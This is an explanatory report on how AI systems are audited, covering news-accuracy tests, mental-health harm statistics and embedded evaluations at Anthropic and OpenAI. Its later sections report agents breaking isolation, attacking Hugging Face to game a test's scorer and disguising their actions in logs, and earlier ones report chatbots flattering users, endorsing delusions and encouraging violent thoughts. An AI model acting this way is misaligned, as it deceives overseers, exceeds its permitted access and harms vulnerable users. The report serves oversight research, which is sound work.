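Accuracy tests need questions with answers that experts can check. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest such tests. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context, and the separation of opinion from fact, according to ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then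 Trust*.

MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* gives the main results:

- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions
- 20% contained invented details or outdated information
- 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing

An accurate answer with a misleading attribution would count toward the 45%, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini accounts for much of the figure. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because AI assistants compete with them for audiences, so ratings from people outside the news industry would be a useful check.

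The study is too small to compare every assistant in every language. Dividing 3,000 answers among four assistants and 14 languages leaves about 54 for each combination, so an error rate of 45% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026. A different test in August 2026 had more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the error, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than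 search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

This does not show that assistants have improved since 2025, because rejecting a well-known falsehood is a different task from summarising the day's news with correct sources. Unlike the EBU study, it includes a comparison with what people would otherwise use. Answers can also change from one day to the next, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. An auditor should therefore ask each question several times, on different days.

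### No single population to test on

A New York auditor can count the people who applied to a particular employer, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent group. People use the same model to screen job applicants in Chicago, ask about medicines in Nairobi and check the news in Prague, and the developer may not know who they are. Any overall error rate or fairness gap depends on how the auditor weights these uses.

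A model might make errors in 10% of its answers in English and 40% in another language. If nine users in ten write in English and the rest write in the other language, the error rate for the average user is 13%. Weighting the two languages equally raises the average to 25%, because the badly served minority counts for more. Since the average depends on the weighting, an auditor should also report the rate for each language.

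An auditor also cannot adapt a test to another country just by translating it. The names and racial categories in the hiring studies are mostly American, so they would reveal little about discrimination by caste in India or against a regional accent in Germany. A developer can test the model on a range of common uses, but an employer who builds a hiring tool on it still needs to test that tool with its own prompts and applicants. Auditors need records of real conversations to find out which uses and groups a general test has left out.

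## Measuring harm in real use

Some harms arise only when a person and a model interact, so an auditor who tests the model alone will miss them. A large trial of medical advice shows how much the results of testing a model alone can differ from the results of testing it with users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to say what might be wrong and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

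| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Another model playing the patient, with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without an assigned model | Higher, with 1.76 times the odds | No significant difference |

The transcripts show two points where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. A model typically offered about two, and only a third of all suggestions were correct.

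Cheaper tests did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's subject, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a scenario also had no relationship to real people's success. The models date from 2024 and the participants were imagining that they were ill, so the percentages probably don't apply to current products. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better models would close the gap, and an auditor would have to repeat the trial to find out.

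Tests for mental health risks have a similar weakness. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study in which psychiatrists gave versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. Every version often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements. The study provides useful evidence about single replies, but *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users who come to harm tend to drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore calls for tests based on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that less than 0.7% of the questions in existing health benchmarks featured self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

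### What companies' usage records show

AI companies have records of what real users ask and how their models reply. Reading them would invade users' privacy, and there are far too many to read anyway. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic analyses conversations without having staff read them:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
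2. A program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that it can sort common topics, but the third step, which discards small groups, may hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which investigates how private information could leak from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, if 76 of 100,000 conversations were harmful and split into two groups of 38, Clio would discard both. Tamkin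 and colleagues also excluded business customers, so their results do not cover companion apps that other companies build on Claude.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, avoided the first problem by having a model grade conversations one at a time and using Clio's grouping only to describe the results. The study searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could weaken a user's judgement in one of three ways: distorting the user's view of reality, replacing the user's moral judgements with the model's, or taking over decisions that depend on the user's values. In one severe pattern, Claude told users they were right about being under surveillance, and each time the users built more elaborate theories.

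OpenAI had published estimates for ChatGPT two months earlier, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
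| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts users over a week and Anthropic counts conversations. OpenAI's figures also describe the user's condition, which ChatGPT may not have contributed to, while most of Anthropic's describe what happened in the conversation.

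An auditor needs these figures broken down by subject, just as error rates need to be broken down by language. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

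Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of this kind of safety, and training models to maximise it might make the problem worse.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimates since October 2025. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports newer survey evidence that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help.

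### Counting rare cases with an imperfect classifier

Companies estimate these rates with classifiers. As in the search for hazardous training documents, false alarms can far outnumber true cases, which makes the count misleading. Suppose 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of true cases, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of other users unflagged. It flags:

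- 0.90 × 700 = 630 true cases
- 0.01 × 999,300 = 9,993 other people

In total, about 10,600 people are flagged, only 6% of whom are true cases. Reporting the flagged share as the rate would give 1.06%, fifteen times the true rate. Tracking the flagged share over time would also mislead, because it would fall by only 3% if the true rate halved.

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the estimate. If *p* is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the flagged share is

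*r* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is (0.010623 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.0007, which is the correct 0.07%.

The correction fails if the auditor is even slightly wrong about specificity. If the auditor assumes 99%, the result depends on the real figure as follows:

| Real specificity | Users flagged per million | "Corrected" rate |
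| --- | --- | --- |
| 98.9% | 11,622 | 0.18% |
| 99.0% | 10,623 | 0.07% |
| 99.1% | 9,624 | −0.04% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can more than double the estimated rate or make it negative. To estimate the rate to within half its value, the auditor would have to measure specificity on about 390,000 users known to be unaffected.

A more practical method is to have clinicians check a random sample of the flagged users. If they reviewed 1,000 and confirmed 59, the auditor could estimate that about 630 of the 10,623 flagged users were true cases, give or take 155. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 700 again, with a range of about 520 to 870. But the clinicians would have to read private conversations. The sensitivity is also hard to establish, because the 70 cases the classifier missed are spread among 989,000 unflagged users, about one in 14,000.

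Clinicians also don't always agree with each other. When experts judged ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. When a problem occurs at a rate below one in a thousand, this much disagreement could change the estimated rate severalfold.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem of false positives and warned that its estimates might change significantly. But it did not publish its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell how much to trust the 0.07% figure.

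The classifier used by Sharma and colleagues flagged only 0.076% of conversations as severely distorting, so its false positive rate can't be higher than about 0.076%, which is much lower than the rate in the example. Even so, a false positive rate of 0.05% would make about two thirds of those flags wrong. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one on this measure, so it doesn't establish how accurate the severe rate is. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

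### Experiments with people

Usage records show what happened in a conversation but not what would have happened with a different model, which researchers can test by random assignment. To study flattery, for example, they can randomly assign participants to two groups, instruct the same model to agree with one group and be candid with the other, and compare what participants do afterwards. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which reported that flattering AI makes people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. Together with the thumbs-up data from Claude, this suggests that people may like AI behaviour that harms them.

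What a trial can show depends on what it compares. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that the chatbot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist or that an ordinary chatbot would have helped. An auditor assessing harm needs to decide whether to compare the model with a safer model, a search engine, another person or nothing.

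Emotional dependence takes longer to study than flattery because it may develop over months. Researchers would have to assign people to different versions of a product, or to different limits on its use, and follow them long enough to see a change. Comparing heavy users with light ones isn't enough, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

A persuasion trial can be shorter. Participants state their opinion, talk to a model that argues for one side, and state their opinion again, while a control group talks to the model about something else. A follow-up survey some weeks later shows whether any change lasted. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average shift of 2.5 points with 80% power takes about 1,570 people in each group. A shift that small could still matter in a close election if the product had hundreds of millions of users.

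These trials can measure common, moderate effects but are poorly suited to rare, severe ones. A trial with 3,000 participants would probably include only one or two who developed psychosis within a year, whatever the chatbot did. Researchers also can't ethically assign someone with delusions to a flattering model, so trials tend to leave out the people most at risk.

### Evidence from outside the companies

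**Donated chats** give outsiders the most detailed view of severe cases. Moore and colleagues obtained logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample of 560. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

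Conversations tended to go on much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or affection. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may write more of them. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions and did not compare the rest with ordinary users' logs, so an auditor can't tell whether 80% is unusual. The logs are more useful as material for realistic tests.

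**Complaints** cover more people in less detail. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of these the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Nobody verified the reports, and the people who submitted them were looking for somewhere to report harm. The researchers therefore treat the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

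Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. But the number of users was also growing, and the form opened in August, when people would have remembered recent events best.

Medical records can reveal harm without patients coming forward, but only if doctors write it down. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of records from nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, which found several whose chatbot use appeared to have made them worse, mainly by strengthening delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 28 patients at an American hospital who had what the researchers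 call AI psychosis. In 64.3% of these cases, the researchers judged that AI had amplified an existing problem rather than triggered it.

**Test accounts** let an auditor examine a whole product without the company's help. The auditor might pose as a 14-year-old who becomes more withdrawn over several weeks, and see whether the product's age checks, memory and crisis messages work as promised. The auditor could also run a second account that differs only in its stated age, as in paired tests for discrimination. But the auditor writes the user's messages, which may not resemble those of real users. In the medical trial, simulated patients were a poor guide to real people.

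**Incident databases and court records** can alert auditors to failures that nobody thought to test for. A database built from press reports grows when journalists become interested in a subject, so its totals don't show how often failures occur. Lawsuits cover even fewer cases, but a court can order a company to hand over complete chats and internal documents. Moore and colleagues mention seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account, so the evidence both sides produce later is more useful to auditors.

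### The missing comparison group

None of this outside evidence shows how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot. Studies put the rate of new psychotic disorders at roughly 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, more than 210,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would talk to it about their delusions.

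Some users were already unwell. In Morrin and colleagues' sample, 32.4% of reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people reporting their own experience, the share was 54.7%. By contrast, 60.7% of the American hospital's 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. A first episode during chatbot use may be a coincidence, because psychosis often begins at the age when people use AI most. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a finding that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice, and notes that these are the peak years for onset.

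Even if a patient was already ill, the chatbot may have turned a manageable condition into a crisis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' use of language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. To detect a 20% increase in new cases by comparing users with similar non-users, researchers would have to follow about 1.6 million people in each group for a year. They would also need to rule out other differences between the groups, which would be difficult now that so many people use AI.

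Companies could get better evidence by releasing an update to a random half of their users first. If the classifier works equally well on both halves, the difference between their flagged shares is

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = (Se + Sp − 1)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The false positives largely cancel, so a small error in specificity no longer invalidates the result. With a million users in each half and the classifier from the earlier example, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to about 0.12%. With ten million in each, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 0.085%. The comparison would show only the effect of the update, not of using a chatbot at all, but that is the effect an auditor needs to know to decide whether the company should have released the update.

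Only the companies have enough records to measure harm in real use. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data even when it would be in the public interest. An auditor would therefore need permission to run a classifier on the company's servers and have clinicians check a sample of what it flags, and would have to ask before the company deletes the conversations.

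Even complete chat records leave out what happens after the user closes the app. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user came back calmer the next day or ended up in hospital. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to fill part of this gap by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Their study will cover only people who are already patients. To learn how often ordinary users become patients, an auditor would need to link a company's records to health records, with the users' consent.

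## Audits inside the company

Much of what an auditor needs, such as users' conversations and unreleased models, never leaves the developer's computers. The developer's staff can examine it, but they work for the company they are judging. Since March 2026, a few outside evaluators have also worked in developers' offices, with access closer to an employee's.

### Internal audit

In banks and other regulated companies, internal auditors usually report to a committee of the board, because a manager who controlled the auditors' pay could suppress an unfavorable finding. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive such reports, but AI developers publish little about who their internal auditors are or whom they report to.

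Internal auditors could catch failures like one at Anthropic, which uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company began using the classifiers in May 2025, but that they did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

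An outsider attacking the public product would have tested different conversations. An internal auditor could have listed every way people reach the model, used each one to send a harmless request that should trigger the classifiers, and checked whether the request appeared in the classifiers' logs. The auditor would need authority over whichever team manages contractors, and the team that builds the classifiers may not have that authority.

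### How a company builds a risk report

Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report, a developer's own written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. The report came out in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers the period from February to mid-July. Building one involves several steps:

1. The company chooses which threats to assess. Anthropic's August report has four, including misaligned models in high-stakes work, known chemical and biological weapons, and AI that automates research.
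2. Staff gather evidence about what the models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work.
3. They argue from this evidence to a rating for each threat, such as "low" or "very low", and specify which models it covers.
4. The company removes confidential details from the public version. It may give a fuller version to an outside reviewer.

The third step is the hardest to check. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. When that happens, staff have to rely more on estimates and opinion, and readers need to know how much these affected the rating.

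### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, METR (2025) published its first review of such a report, a pilot in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

For these reviews, Anthropic gives METR unpublished material as well as the report. For example, the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR says Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with it during other joint work. METR's staff assess whether the evidence is adequate and the reasoning is sound, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

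Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument and concluded in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, the company overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

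A small staff survey is weak evidence even if everyone agrees, because the staff could be wrong and the sample could miss people who disagree. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to 18% of all staff might still think it could, at 95% confidence.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated a field might not announce it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it wrote a second review of the planned changes. It recommended that readers use the first review. If they used the second, a company could erase a bad verdict by revising its report.

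In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the overall rating, agreeing that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had by July 15 were low. But it thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An important question was whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more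 informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. Only a reviewer with both versions could have discovered the omission.

### Seven questions about embedded assessments

A reviewer who works from a risk report depends heavily on what the company decides to share. In an embedded assessment, outsiders have access like an employee's and can investigate whatever looks odd. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. It divides the design of such an assessment into seven questions.

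| Question | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; the models' alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Computer systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees and a reason for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
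| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after an event; unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
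| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body if these fail |

The agents in the first row are AI systems that do a developer's own research and other internal work. To audit the monitoring of these agents, evaluators must check whether the monitors cover all the important activity, whether they detect harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond. The success rates at these stages multiply. If the monitors cover 90% of harmful actions and flag 80% of those, and staff deal properly with 70% of the flags, the company deals properly with only about half of the harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50).

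The findings of a short assessment soon go out of date because developers often change their models and monitors. If the developer picks the date, it can also fix or hide problems beforehand. Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits as a temporary measure where continuous assessment is not yet possible.

Evaluators who sign a confidentiality agreement need to settle beforehand whom they can tell about what they find. This matters most when a company refuses to fix something dangerous, because the agreement might prevent them from warning anyone else.

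Developers have reasons besides the risk to trade secrets to hesitate about letting evaluators work on site. Evaluators may find evidence of wrongdoing that exposes the company to lawsuits, and they take up employees' time. To limit leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before taking certain later jobs. They argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access because the developer controls the computers and what leaves the building.

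### Six days at OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

The second came after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

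About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible, and many were looking for ways to trick the program that scored it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

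The investigation covered seven questions agreed on by OpenAI and the investigators, including what the agents did, how they cooperated and why they joined in. OpenAI also set the dates. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. These limits made the work manageable in a few days, but they left out whether OpenAI's safeguards would now prevent a similar attack, which is what an auditor of the company would most want to know.

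According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant data from OpenAI's systems. If they had been able to query the model, they could have recreated the situation with one detail changed, such as making every task possible, to see whether the agents still cheated. Instead, they had to infer motives from what the agents had written at the time.

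OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit for the investigators at the end of July. It invited them back in early August, after their first report raised questions about how it had put the datasets together, and again in mid-August to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work, so a report written after the planned two days would have contained that mistake.

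Working eight hours a day for all six days, the three investigators would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and every transcript was extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of their figures are rough as a result, but the main findings do not depend on exact counts.

The records were not entirely trustworthy, because agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the cases they found were small, but an auditor cannot assume that others will be. A developer needs to keep a second record that its agents cannot alter, so that auditors can compare the two.

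### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next, much longer study examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models improve twice as fast has half as much time to test each advance. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

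METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this index since October 2025 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio of the two rates is 1.9.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
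| --- | --- |
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty, because it is valid only if the main analysis of the scores is right. The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models are. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

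These figures cannot settle whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either answer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic's policy requires progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI is the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" it.

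The second condition is also in dispute. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the speed has doubled, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. But researchers also use computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

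progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If it also doubled its research computing power, it would need only twice as much.

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, one could still call AI the underlying cause. An embedded evaluator is well placed to check this assumption, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published study.

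### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research might help competitors do the same and so increase the danger that METR was studying. But withholding those details also serves the company's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

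METR's main protection is its right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether the conclusions depend on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that the public argument is incomplete, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. This is a lot to ask, because METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making any secrets public.

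Redaction has damaged some audits more than others. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what METR noted in the text, although OpenAI allowed at most thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Redaction seems to do the most damage when the evidence of danger is also valuable to competitors, as evidence about faster research nearly always is.

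### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee level" access. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no shares in the company, and do not depend on it. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the six-person team has company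 equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
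| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | The models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

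Goodfire's work is closer to contract research than to an audit, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz (2026) makes much the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its assessment checks OpenAI's own evaluations. The assessment could therefore show whether the company's usual evidence can be trusted.

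Apollo's assignment most resembles an audit because it starts from claims. Apollo will look for evidence that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single transcript could refute the claim about internal use, but supporting it would take access to a large share of that use.

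The agreement may not provide enough access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI gives evaluators the resources it considers relevant to each assessment, such as selected checkpoints, code and training data. By early December, Apollo had said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion on its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

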